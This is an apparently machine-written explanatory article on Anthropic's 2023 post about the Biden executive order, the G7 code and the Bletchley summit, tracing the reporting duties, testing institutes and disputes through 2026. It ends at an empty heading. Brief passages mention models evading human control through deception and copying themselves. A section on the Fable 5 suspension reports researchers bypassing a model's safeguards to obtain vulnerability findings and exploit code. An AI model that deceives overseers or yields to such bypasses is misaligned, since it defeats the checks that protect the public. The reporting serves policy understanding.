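# Anthropic's November 2023 Post on the US Executive Order, the G7 Code of Conduct and the Bletchley Park Summit

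## The post and the week it responded to

On 5 November 2023 the AI company Anthropic published *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct, and Bletchley Park Summit* (2023), a post of about 900 words on three things governments had done since the previous Monday. President Biden had signed an executive order on artificial intelligence, the G7 (a group of seven large industrial democracies) had issued a code of conduct for AI developers, and the British government had held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Anthropic approved of all three. The post is now of interest mostly because of when it appeared. Governments were only beginning to write rules for the most capable AI models, and a company that built such models said publicly which of those efforts it supported and what it would do about them.

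### Anthropic and its earlier promises

Anthropic was then a young San Francisco company. It is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. In July 2023, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, tech giants join White House initiative to address AI risks* (2023) described Anthropic and Inflection as "well-funded AI startups" that had together raised more than $1.7 billion within a few months. On the summit's first day, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25* reported another $2 billion for Anthropic from Google. Anthropic's Claude 2 was a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time, so any rule for frontier models would apply to the company. In September it had published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties the safeguards on its models to how dangerous their capabilities are, and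 it hoped others would copy the policy.

On 21 July 2023 Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had also made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to test new models with inside and outside experts, share information about risks with each other and with governments, guard unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against theft, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what models can and cannot do, research harms such as bias, and work on problems like cancer and climate change. Commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, so they did not cover Claude 2. The companies intended the commitments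 to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House, in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and said that an executive order was coming.

Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept their word. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later tried to check from outside in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 signatories on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. Anthropic was among the six highest scorers, which all received at least 60%. A company could keep its commitments and still score low, since the companies had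 mostly not promised to publish evidence. Biden's successor rescinded the executive order but left the commitments in place. In early 2025 Anthropic removed them from its website, as People of Color in Tech reported in *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), though Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour them.

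Much of what governments wanted from AI companies in 2023 was testing. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can find a security hole in software or help a novice towards a biological weapon. In red teaming, testers act as attackers and try to draw dangerous or unwanted behaviour out of the model. Biden's order defines red teaming more loosely, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Courtney Lang (2023) pointed out in *AI governance on a global stage*, an analysis for the Atlantic Council think tank, that this is much broader than the meaning in cybersecurity, where a red team attacks a system to break into it.

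The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, was to write the methods for such tests. NIST develops measurements and technical standards but does not regulate companies. Its best-known work on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary guidance.

### Seven days, and what each text could compel

On Monday 30 October, Biden signed Executive Order 14110 and the G7 released its code, which came out of the Hiroshima Process, a series of talks Japan had launched in May. On Wednesday 1 November, the countries at Bletchley Park agreed a joint declaration, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The same day Vice President Kamala Harris, speaking at the US embassy in London, announced an American AI safety institute inside NIST. On Thursday a smaller group of governments met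 ten companies and laboratories to discuss testing new models, and Britain launched its own AI safety institute. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's record of that meeting, lists Anthropic among those present. Anthropic published its post that Sunday.

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide from the research service of the US Congress, explains that such an order has legal effect only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. So a president can tell NIST to write guidelines, but he needs a statute to impose a duty on a private company. Most of Biden's order was directed at the government itself. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, count more than 100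 actions for over 50 federal bodies. To place requirements on AI developers, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

The closing section of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) limited the order in two ways. Agencies were to carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Biden could assign tasks to NIST but could not give it new money to do them. The order also gave nobody a right to sue the government if the work was not done. A president can generally revoke any earlier president's order, and President Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A further order, published in the Federal Register (2025) eleven days later, required officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order.

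The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is not binding. It offers "voluntary guidance" and asks developers to follow it while the seven governments "develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". Its wording is inconsistent. Some passages state that organizations "should" do something, others only encourage it, and a few state that organizations "commit to" it, which can only be true of those that have chosen to sign up. The governments left any means of monitoring for later.

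The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is even softer. Its signatories, 28 countries and the European Union, write mainly about themselves, using the verbs "affirm", "resolve" and "welcome". In the one passage about companies, they say that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety and encourage them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce harmful capabilities. This encouragement may influence a company that wants to sell to those governments, but it creates no duty. The executive order was the only measure Anthropic was about to welcome that could oblige a company to do anything.

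### What Anthropic wrote

The post covers the executive order, the code of conduct, the summit and the new safety institutes in turn, then ends with a short conclusion. Much of it describes the week's events for readers who had not followed them. The opening, for example, describes an executive order of over 100 pages that ranges from privacy and bias to catastrophic risks and instructs government departments to appoint Chief AI Officers.

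Anthropic first endorsed the new work Biden had given NIST on evaluations, secure software development and risk management, saying it was "encouraged" and had asked for similar measures before. It also backed the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a scheme to give academic researchers access to computing power and data, and said it looked forward to "finding ways to support" it. That wording committed Anthropic to very little, but the company seems to have acted on it. Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, that it is taking part in the pilot.

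Anthropic's most definite commitment in the post concerns the G7 code. The company "supports" the code, which "will inform our development and deployment practices, alongside the White House Commitments". To be informed by a code is to take it into account, so a company could read all eleven of the recommended actions, decide against several of them and still have kept its word. However, the G7 had asked only for a "risk-based approach" to voluntary guidance, so there was little to be bound by, and Anthropic's Transparency Hub still lists the code as a related commitment next to the company's risk assessments, security measures and public reports. Anthropic also thought that the code could become a baseline for domestic regulation if enough governments and companies endorsed it.

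The post did the same with Anthropic's own policy in the part on the summit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had spoken at Bletchley about the RSP, and the company hoped that other developers would use the policy as a guide and that governments would use it as a prototype for regulation. The post added in brackets, "though crucially, not as an alternative to regulation". This reservation concerns a possible misuse of Anthropic's own policy and does not criticize anything the governments had done at Bletchley.

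Anthropic also welcomed the declaration, and highlighted that China and developing countries were among the signatories. It hoped that the declaration and a planned international assessment of the research on frontier AI would "spur concrete and sustained international cooperation". This can be read as a second, very mild reservation, because it implies that the declaration did not yet provide concrete cooperation. Most readers in 2023 would have taken it for ordinary goodwill.

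The longest part of the post is on the safety institutes. Staff of the British taskforce that was about to become the UK institute had already been testing frontier models in private, including Anthropic's. The company called this its most technically sophisticated interaction with a government so far and wanted more of the same. This part also contains the remaining reservation, again in brackets, that NIST should get more money given how much it now had to do. Anthropic did not name Congress, but Congress controls appropriations. This is the most practical of the three reservations, and it concerns a real weakness of the order.

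Anthropic then argued that measurement matters because governments cannot regulate sensibly what they cannot measure. It added that independent testing protocols would help "less-resourced companies" compete with large ones, because everyone would face the same safety evaluations. The first claim is hard to dispute. The second is plausible for the cost of designing tests, which a public body would cover instead of the small firm. It is less obvious for the cost of running the tests and fixing the problems they reveal, which would burden a firm with few staff more than Google. The post does not discuss these costs.

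Anthropic ended the post by describing "a new phase of AI safety and policy work". It promised to play its part and to encourage "a safety race to the top", in which developers try to outdo each other on safety instead of cutting corners to release first. It set no date or measure for this, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether the company had kept its promise.

### How others read the week

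Outside analysts viewed the order more favorably than the voluntary texts. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, expected "meaningful progress" from the order but warned that voluntary commitments are no substitute for binding law. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said in *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* that the order was a work plan as much as a rule, and that Congress was the biggest obstacle to going further. After the summit, CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* reported one policymaker's view that binding international rules were unlikely any time soon. Industry was split. Microsoft's president praised the order, while NetChoice, a technology trade group, called it a "red tape wishlist".

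Several of these readers focused on the requirement that developers of the most powerful models give the government their safety test results. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *AI View* (2023), put it first among the order's effects on the private sector. Lang was wary of relying too much on red teaming but called this requirement "perhaps the toothiest obligation" of the week. Anthropic did not mention it in its post, though the company would have to comply if it trained a large enough model.

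## The US executive order: testing standards welcomed, reporting duties not mentioned

Most of what Anthropic praised in the executive order is in section 4.1, which gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to produce guidance for AI developers. NIST had to write a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework covering generative AI, meaning models that produce content such as text and images. It also had to extend its Secure Software Development Framework, a set of practices for writing software that is hard to attack, to cover the most capable models. Finally, it had to write guidance on evaluating harmful capabilities, for example in cybersecurity and biology, and guidelines for red teaming.

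The order also gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the scheme for academics that Anthropic had supported since its founding. The foundation met the deadline. In January 2024 the White House (2024) reported that contributors included 11 federal agencies and more than 25 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies.

None of this obliged Anthropic to do anything. Section 4.2, which follows directly after the passage on NIST, did.

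### The duty to report

Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The order, as printed in the Federal Register, defines this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model that meets these criteria is covered even if its developer adds safeguards.

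Such a company had to tell the government what training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that training from attack. It had to report who held the model's weights and how it guarded them. It also had to report the results of red teaming and what it had done to make the model safer. Anyone with a large enough computing cluster had to report the cluster's location and computing power.

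Section 4.2 was connected to the work Anthropic had praised because companies would have to report the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidelines once those were written. Until then, they had to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The order did not require them to run those tests, so a company that had never tested for biological risks would have had no results to report. Section 4.2 also did not let the Commerce Department stop a training run or a release.

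Nobody can tell before training whether a model will be good at dangerous tasks, so the order also set provisional thresholds based on computing power, which developers can measure. The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The duty also covered computing clusters that were housed in one data center, had fast enough connections, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

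A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold for clusters, running at its full theoretical speed, would need 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, to train a model up to the threshold for models. Real training runs are slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% of the theoretical speed, the same run would take about 29 days. So a company that owned a reportable cluster could produce a reportable general-purpose model in about a month, and the government would hear about the cluster even if the company had not yet decided what to train on it. The same cluster would reach the much lower biological threshold in about 17 minutes at full speed, or 42 minutes at 40%.

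The order's reporting duty was prominent in public accounts. The White House (2023) fact sheet issued with the order listed the duty to share safety test results first, and Roll Call's headline, *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023), covered only that duty.

### What Anthropic had asked for

Anthropic had been lobbying for more NIST funding since well before the order. In April 2023, its *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023) asked Congress to raise the agency's AI funding by $15 million over that year's level, including $5 million that NIST had already requested. The money would pay for 22 more positions and roughly double the agency's AI staff. By Anthropic's reading of past budgets, Congress had last met NIST's AI request in full in the 2020 budget, and funding had stagnated since 2022. The bracketed remark about NIST's funding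 in the November post briefly repeated this request without the figure. The $15 million was probably too low by November, since Anthropic had calculated it before Biden's order gave NIST its new tasks.

The company's requests in June went much further. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* responded to a consultation by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, also part of the Commerce Department. It proposed that developers register large training runs confidentially with the government before starting them, giving the model's size and type, the computing power, the completion date, a safety plan and the procedures for halting the run. It suggested 10²⁶ operations as "a plausible bar for now". Anthropic also wanted the government to make companies disclose how they evaluated their models and what they found, though not necessarily in public. Once there were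 enough qualified testers outside the AI companies, it wanted the law to require outside red teaming before advanced models were released.

Biden's order came close to creating the registry Anthropic had requested. It covered planned training as well as finished models, and its provisional threshold was the number Anthropic had suggested, though officials may have arrived at that round figure independently. The order partly met the request for disclosure by making companies report their red-teaming results, but not every evaluation. It did not require outside testing. Anthropic had got much of one major request and some of another within five months, yet in its post the company thanks the government only for the guidance and the research pilot.

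It is unclear why the post left out the rest. It was short and covered three sets of announcements. Anthropic may have thought the duty too uncontroversial to need comment, or it may have wanted to see the details first. It may have been reluctant to praise a computing-power threshold, because the June comment calls such thresholds a poor proxy for what a model can do, although it also proposes one as a stopgap. Anthropic may also have seen little to gain from praising a legal duty that other AI companies might resent. The June comment makes it unlikely that Anthropic opposed the duty. But someone who learned about the order only from the post would have thought it was a program of research and guidance.

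### Does measurement have to come first?

Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), published with the April memo, had already made the post's argument about measurement and regulation at greater length. Regulators cannot treat dangerous models differently from harmless ones unless they can tell them apart. Developers cannot predict everything a model will do, because some abilities appear abruptly as models grow and others are discovered only after release. If the available tests are also weak, a government that sets a safety standard is likely to burden harmless models and let dangerous ones through.

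Anthropic had good reasons to call the tests weak. It had published a post in October on the difficulty of evaluating AI systems, and the June comment gives examples. Eight academics spent six months building one test of social bias, and developers still had to write their own software to run it. Red teamers who fail to get dangerous information out of a model have not shown that the model lacks it. When the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, examined whether Anthropic's models could spread and gather resources on their own, its auditors relied heavily on help from Anthropic's staff.

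These examples also weaken the claim that shared tests would help smaller companies compete. If specialist auditors need a developer's own experts to bring out what a model can do, a small firm with few such experts will still struggle, even when the test is free. The order's main threshold did more for small firms, because a company that could not afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations had no general-purpose model to report. The exception was biology, where a university laboratory might have crossed the lower threshold.

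Putting measurement first can delay rules for years. Models keep changing, so tests are never finished, and a company that prefers no rules can always object that the science is not ready. The June comment itself warns policymakers against fixed standards and describes testing, at least in the near term, as joint research between auditors and AI companies "rather than a compliance exercise". Taken alone, that would be a reason to delay binding rules for a long time.

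Yet most of what Anthropic requested in June did not depend on better tests. A registry requires no test of dangerous capabilities, since the developer only has to count operations and describe its plans. Companies can disclose their evaluations even if these are poor, and the comment argues that disclosure would show researchers and officials where the tests fall short. A regulator needs good measurement only when it wants to hold back a model for exceeding some level of risk. The April post also presented funding for NIST as a complement to other policies. So Anthropic's fuller position was that some rules should come early and help improve the tests.

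Biden's order worked similarly. Companies had to report the results of whatever tests they had run, and would switch to NIST's methods once those existed. The November post repeats the argument for measurement but doesn't mention rules that could take effect before the methods were ready, which makes Anthropic seem more willing to wait for regulation than it had been in June.

### What became of the order

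NIST did most of what section 4.1 required. On 26 July 2024, the deadline, it published final versions of both companion documents and a first draft of guidelines on preventing the misuse of dual-use models. Congress provided less funding than Anthropic had hoped for. In March 2024 it cut NIST's total budget by about a tenth, but allowed up to $10 million for the new AI safety institute.

The reporting duty took effect only in part. In January 2024 the White House announced that developers of the most powerful systems "now must share" their safety test results. According to its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department had in fact sent a mandatory survey on 26 January to companies it had identified as developing or planning such systems. The order had called for information "on an ongoing basis", but the department did not propose a system for that until September.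 Companies would have reported every quarter, including their plans for the following six months, and the government would have kept the reports confidential, as Anthropic had wanted. The law firm Akin Gump noted in *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* that the proposal kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models but would count only clusters with connections three times as fast as the order had specified.

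The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The one direct duty on developers had led to a survey, but not to the regular reporting that Biden had ordered.

Trump returned to the subject after Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that its new model Mythos was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June he signed *Executive Order 14409* (White House, 2026), which told officials to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and put the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models are "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

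Biden's order required companies to hand over information but did not ask for access to their models, while Trump's asked for access but made nothing compulsory. Trump's scheme was voluntary for legal as well as political reasons. An essay in Just Security, an online law journal, pointed out that his order invokes no statute under which he could have imposed licensing, whereas Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act to require reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the voluntary scheme would have gaps if major developers stayed out. It also noted that the new tasks had to be funded from existing budgets, a weakness Anthropic had also seen in Biden's order.

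The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* was more hopeful. It argued that a mandatory system would need a government benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and that this made Trump's order a sturdier foundation than Biden's. This is close to Anthropic's 2023 argument, and it is right that counting operations is a weak measure. But the benchmark covers only hacking, while the reports required under Biden's order also covered biological weapons and self-replication. The benchmark is also classified, so outsiders cannot check it.

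### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could stop a release without using the benchmark. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

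The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that weaker models, including a competitor's, could find the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the change. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

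Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* connects the episode to the end of Biden's order, arguing that Trump had discarded tools meant to reveal this kind of risk, including the collection of red-teaming results. That is plausible for risks in general, but it does not explain this case well. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Officials had plenty of information about Fable 5 but no agreed standard for how serious a flaw must be before the government withdraws a model, and reports under section 4.2 would not have supplied one.

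Anthropic obeyed the directive but objected to how the government had decided on it. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute and through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days before the directive, Amodei had called for mandatory third-party testing for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, reviving a demand from June 2023. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also offered to help write a voluntary standard for the industry, and said the eventual rules should be law and apply equally to all frontier developers.

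After the directive, OpenAI limited the 26 June launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that companies could hardly refuse such requests after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, and that Biden's requirements had been small by comparison. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mainly criticized the government's approach as unpredictable. Both criticisms are fair. Biden's order had at least specified in advance which models it covered and what companies had to report.

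The administration finished its voluntary framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still secret. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. Anthropic had expected shared tests to help small companies compete with large ones, but small companies cannot prepare for tests they are not allowed to see.

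## The G7 code and the Bletchley summit: voluntary promises and government testing

The G7 code is a public, eight-page document. Its eleven actions build on the White House commitments of July 2023.

Much of the code is about finding and handling risks. It says developers should test a system at several points, especially before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. The G7 listed risks to look for, including help with biological weapons and hacking, models that copy themselves, biased output and disinformation. After release, developers should watch for misuse and incidents and fix the problems they find. They should also publish a risk management policy and protect model weights, even from their own employees, with a "robust insider threat detection program".

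Other actions are about openness. Developers should publish a report on every significant new release, including details of safety evaluations and the results of red teaming. They should tell other companies and public authorities what they learn about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. They should also label AI-generated content, where technically feasible, so that users can recognize it. The rest of the code covers safety research, work on problems such as climate change and health, technical standards, and data. The wording on data is the weakest, since the G7 only encouraged developers to protect privacy and respect copyright.

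The post's one-sentence summary of the code mentions evaluations, information sharing, governance, security and transparency, but not copyright or personal data.

### A baseline for regulation

The G7 meant the code as a stopgap until governments had written fuller rules, while Anthropic hoped national laws would start from it. According to the UK government, participants at Bletchley expected the code to set a baseline for developers.

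Anthropic's version would appeal to a company selling in many countries, because similar laws are cheaper to comply with than different ones. But the G7 had said that jurisdictions might implement the actions in their own ways. Legislators would also have had to rewrite most of the actions before making them law, because a court could enforce very little of a duty to take "appropriate measures" that are "commensurate to the risks".

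Binding rules came from the EU and California instead. The EU was already working on its AI Act when the G7 released its code, and Anthropic later announced that it intended to sign the code of practice that accompanies the act. In December 2025 the company published a separate framework for complying with SB 53, California's law on frontier models. The framework covers testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights and responding to incidents, all of which the G7 had recommended. The G7 code was therefore a fair guide to what later rules would contain, but the overlap doesn't show that California's legislators drew on it.

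Inflection AI endorsed the code more fully than Anthropic did. Its *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, published the same day as the code, reproduced all eleven actions with the words "we support them all". Anthropic promised less but described the code more accurately, since Inflection wrote that the code "requires" companies to disclose their risk policies even though it is voluntary.

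### Reporting to the OECD

The G7 had promised to develop ways of monitoring the code and gave this job to the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries. On 7 February 2025 the OECD launched the questionnaire described in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Organizations use it to describe how their practices match the code, and the OECD publishes their answers.

The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced reports from 19 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school. Inflection was not among them, but by then Microsoft had hired its chief executive and most of its staff. The first round ended with 25 reports. The OECD has since opened a second version, which still relies on self-reporting, to a wider range of organizations, including those that deploy AI systems without developing them. It planned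 to analyze the reports it received by 1 September 2026.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which the OECD published in April, shows how little a company can write and still take part. The questionnaire has 39 questions, some with several parts. Anthropic answered 36 of them by referring the reader to its own Transparency Hub, often without adding anything. The other three answers were a "yes" to whether the company uses incident reports to identify risks, a short account of staff training, and a description of how users learn that they are talking to an AI.

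It makes sense for Anthropic to describe its practices once and keep the description current, because it has signed up to several overlapping sets of promises. But the hub doesn't always contain the answer. For instance, the OECD asked whether companies had the insider threat program that the G7 had recommended, and Anthropic pointed to a section of the hub headed "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards". In November 2024 that section listed security controls, outside assessments and threat modeling, but no program for detecting insider threats. The corresponding section in August 2025 didn't include one either. Anthropic may well have such a program, but its answer doesn't show whether it does.

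The hub also changes. By July 2026 Anthropic had shortened that heading to "Cybersecurity Safeguards", so anyone checking the 2025 report would have to use the company's archived copies. A report meant to record a company's practices in one quarter should describe those practices itself.

### The missing White House commitments

Anthropic had launched the hub in November 2024. In *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, Swift (2024) counted 72 promises on it and reported that the company hoped other developers would follow. A little over three months later, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that the White House commitments had disappeared from the hub. The hub still listed a separate set of promises made to the Biden administration on image-based sexual abuse.

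The removal came only weeks after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, so it was easy to suspect a political motive. People of Color in Tech reported that Jack Clark denied this was a change of policy. Clark said that the removal was unintentional, that Anthropic was working on a fix, and that the company still followed the commitments. The White House commitments were back in the hub's full list by August 2025, which supports his statement about the fix. They were fourth of eight, the same position as in November 2024.

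The G7 code never disappeared in this way. In July 2026 Anthropic cited it under 13 headings on the hub, and described its own position more strongly than in 2023. It had written in the post that the code would "inform" its practices, and on the hub it writes that "we adhere to" frameworks such as the code. The code leaves so much to a developer's judgment that it is hard to say what adhering involves. On labeling, for example, Anthropic reports that it has explored watermarking and is preparing to comply with "applicable laws" by their deadlines, so the law seems to be prompting the company to do more than the code did.

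### The Bletchley Declaration and the scientific report

The declaration's main practical result was the scientific assessment that Anthropic had welcomed. Governments agreed to work towards a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks of frontier AI. The UK then commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to lead a report on the state of the science, with advice from a panel that included representatives of the participating countries. The report was modelled on the work of the UN's climate panel, which summarizes research for governments that may disagree about what to do.

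Bengio's project became the International AI Safety Report. Nearly 100 experts published the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before the next major summit in Paris, and a second edition followed in February 2026. In its statement on the Paris summit, Anthropic cited the report as evidence that general-purpose AI could contribute to catastrophic misuse or escape human control, and argued that international discussions had to address such security risks more fully. The scientific work Anthropic had welcomed was going well, but much of the cooperation the company had hoped it would lead to had not yet happened.

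The summits came to focus less on safety. At New Delhi in 2026, companies made voluntary pledges that aimed to broaden access to frontier AI as well as promote responsible use, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. Anthropic cites these pledges on its hub under economic research and access to its models, but not under any of the headings on risk.

### Did the companies promise access before release?

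Anthropic's post omits an important result of the summit, the statement that the UK government published after the meeting on safety testing on 2 November. In it, the participants, including Anthropic, "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. Developers accepted a responsibility to "devise and conduct" safety tests. Governments recognized their growing role in making sure that outsiders also tested frontier models before and after release.

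Under the statement, each government mainly sees to the testing of models "developed within their countries", which for Claude means the United States. The governments added that countries where a model is in use could still act to protect their citizens, so Britain had some claim to be involved. But the statement does not make the British institute Anthropic's tester, and no company commits in it to give a government access to a model.

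Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, described a firmer arrangement. Kinnard (2023), in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, reported that he had announced a "landmark agreement" on testing models before their release, and that companies including Anthropic had agreed to "deepen access" to their models. The British government wrote in its Chair's Summary that companies had agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and it "welcomed commitments" from them to let its new institute test frontier models before deployment.

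So the promise of early access appears in the British government's accounts of the meeting but not in the joint statement. The companies may have made it in conversation, or Sunak's government may have presented general goodwill as a commitment. Anthropic could have settled the matter in its post three days later. It praised the British testing so far, but did not state whether it had promised the institute its next model. (Sunak later became a senior adviser to Anthropic, with restrictions set out in the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*. The appointment is no evidence of what the companies agreed in 2023.)

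According to the Chair's Summary, several participants at the summit thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Others suggested that governments should test models during training, or should in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. The participants left these ideas for later summits.

### Claude 3 and the agreements that followed

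Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, four months after the summit. In April, the Center for AI Safety relayed a Politico report that the British institute had had no opportunity to test it before release. OpenAI and Meta had not provided early access either. Only Google DeepMind, based in London, had done so. Clark told Politico that "pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

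Testing does pose real difficulties. People at other companies worried about leaks of intellectual property and delays to their releases, and Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to follow American rules. But Google DeepMind had managed to give the institute access, so Clark's answer does more to explain why Anthropic found testing inconvenient than why no testing took place.

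The Center for AI Safety took the episode as a strong signal that companies would not keep safety promises that conflicted with their business interests. Some readers of its newsletter doubted that the companies had promised anything. Another commenter cited press quotations from Sunak's speech and a government press release to argue that the companies had probably made a verbal agreement and violated its spirit, but had not broken any specific written commitment. This seems the fairest reading. When Politico approached the companies, none of those it quoted denied that there had been an agreement. Anthropic had also praised the British testing in its own post, yet it released its next generation of models without giving the institute a chance to test them first.

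In August 2024, Anthropic signed an agreement that gave the American institute access to major new models before and after their release. That autumn, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. This showed that testing before release was feasible within a year of the summit, without any new law.

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic continued to work with both.

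### Government testing in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic still listed both institutes on its hub as outside testers, along with the nonprofit METR. It did not say there which models each had tested, whether the testing came before release, or what the testers found. Readers have to look for this in Anthropic's reports on individual models.

In the United States, testing had become closer but also less predictable, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June showed. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reported that, as part of the effort to bring the model back, an Anthropic expert went line by line with government specialists through how the company's models behave under stress. This review was far more detailed than anything the companies discussed at Bletchley. But it happened after the release and during a dispute, and Axios reported that much work remained on a process for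 approving future models.

Anthropic no longer thinks that openness and goodwill are enough. It has argued that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims, penalize unsafe practices and, as a last resort, slow or block the release of a model that could cause a catastrophe. The British institute could do none of this when Anthropic praised it in 2023, and could test only what companies chose to show it.

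The June directive showed another limit on what the British institute can do. The directive's ban on access by foreign nationals, as quoted by Just Security, made no exception for allied governments, so it would have covered British testers. At Bletchley, governments had planned to share test results with other countries where a model would be used. Less than three years later, the US government showed that it could stop those countries from using or testing Anthropic's newest models.

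## The Responsible Scaling Policy as a model for regulation

Governments left the Bletchley summit with little power to make a company hold back a dangerous model. In his speech there, Amodei explained Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which already committed the company to holding back such models itself. He hoped governments would turn the best parts of such policies into a system of testing and auditing that held companies to account, but he did not want them to copy the RSP into law.

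Amodei began by saying that AI models would keep improving because the computing power available for AI was growing eightfold a year. Particular abilities could still appear abruptly, however, as Anthropic had argued in April. He compared this to a car maker that had some chance of finding a rocket booster on each new model. Such a company would have to check every model for new abilities and decide beforehand what to do if it found one.

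### Safety levels and the if-then rule

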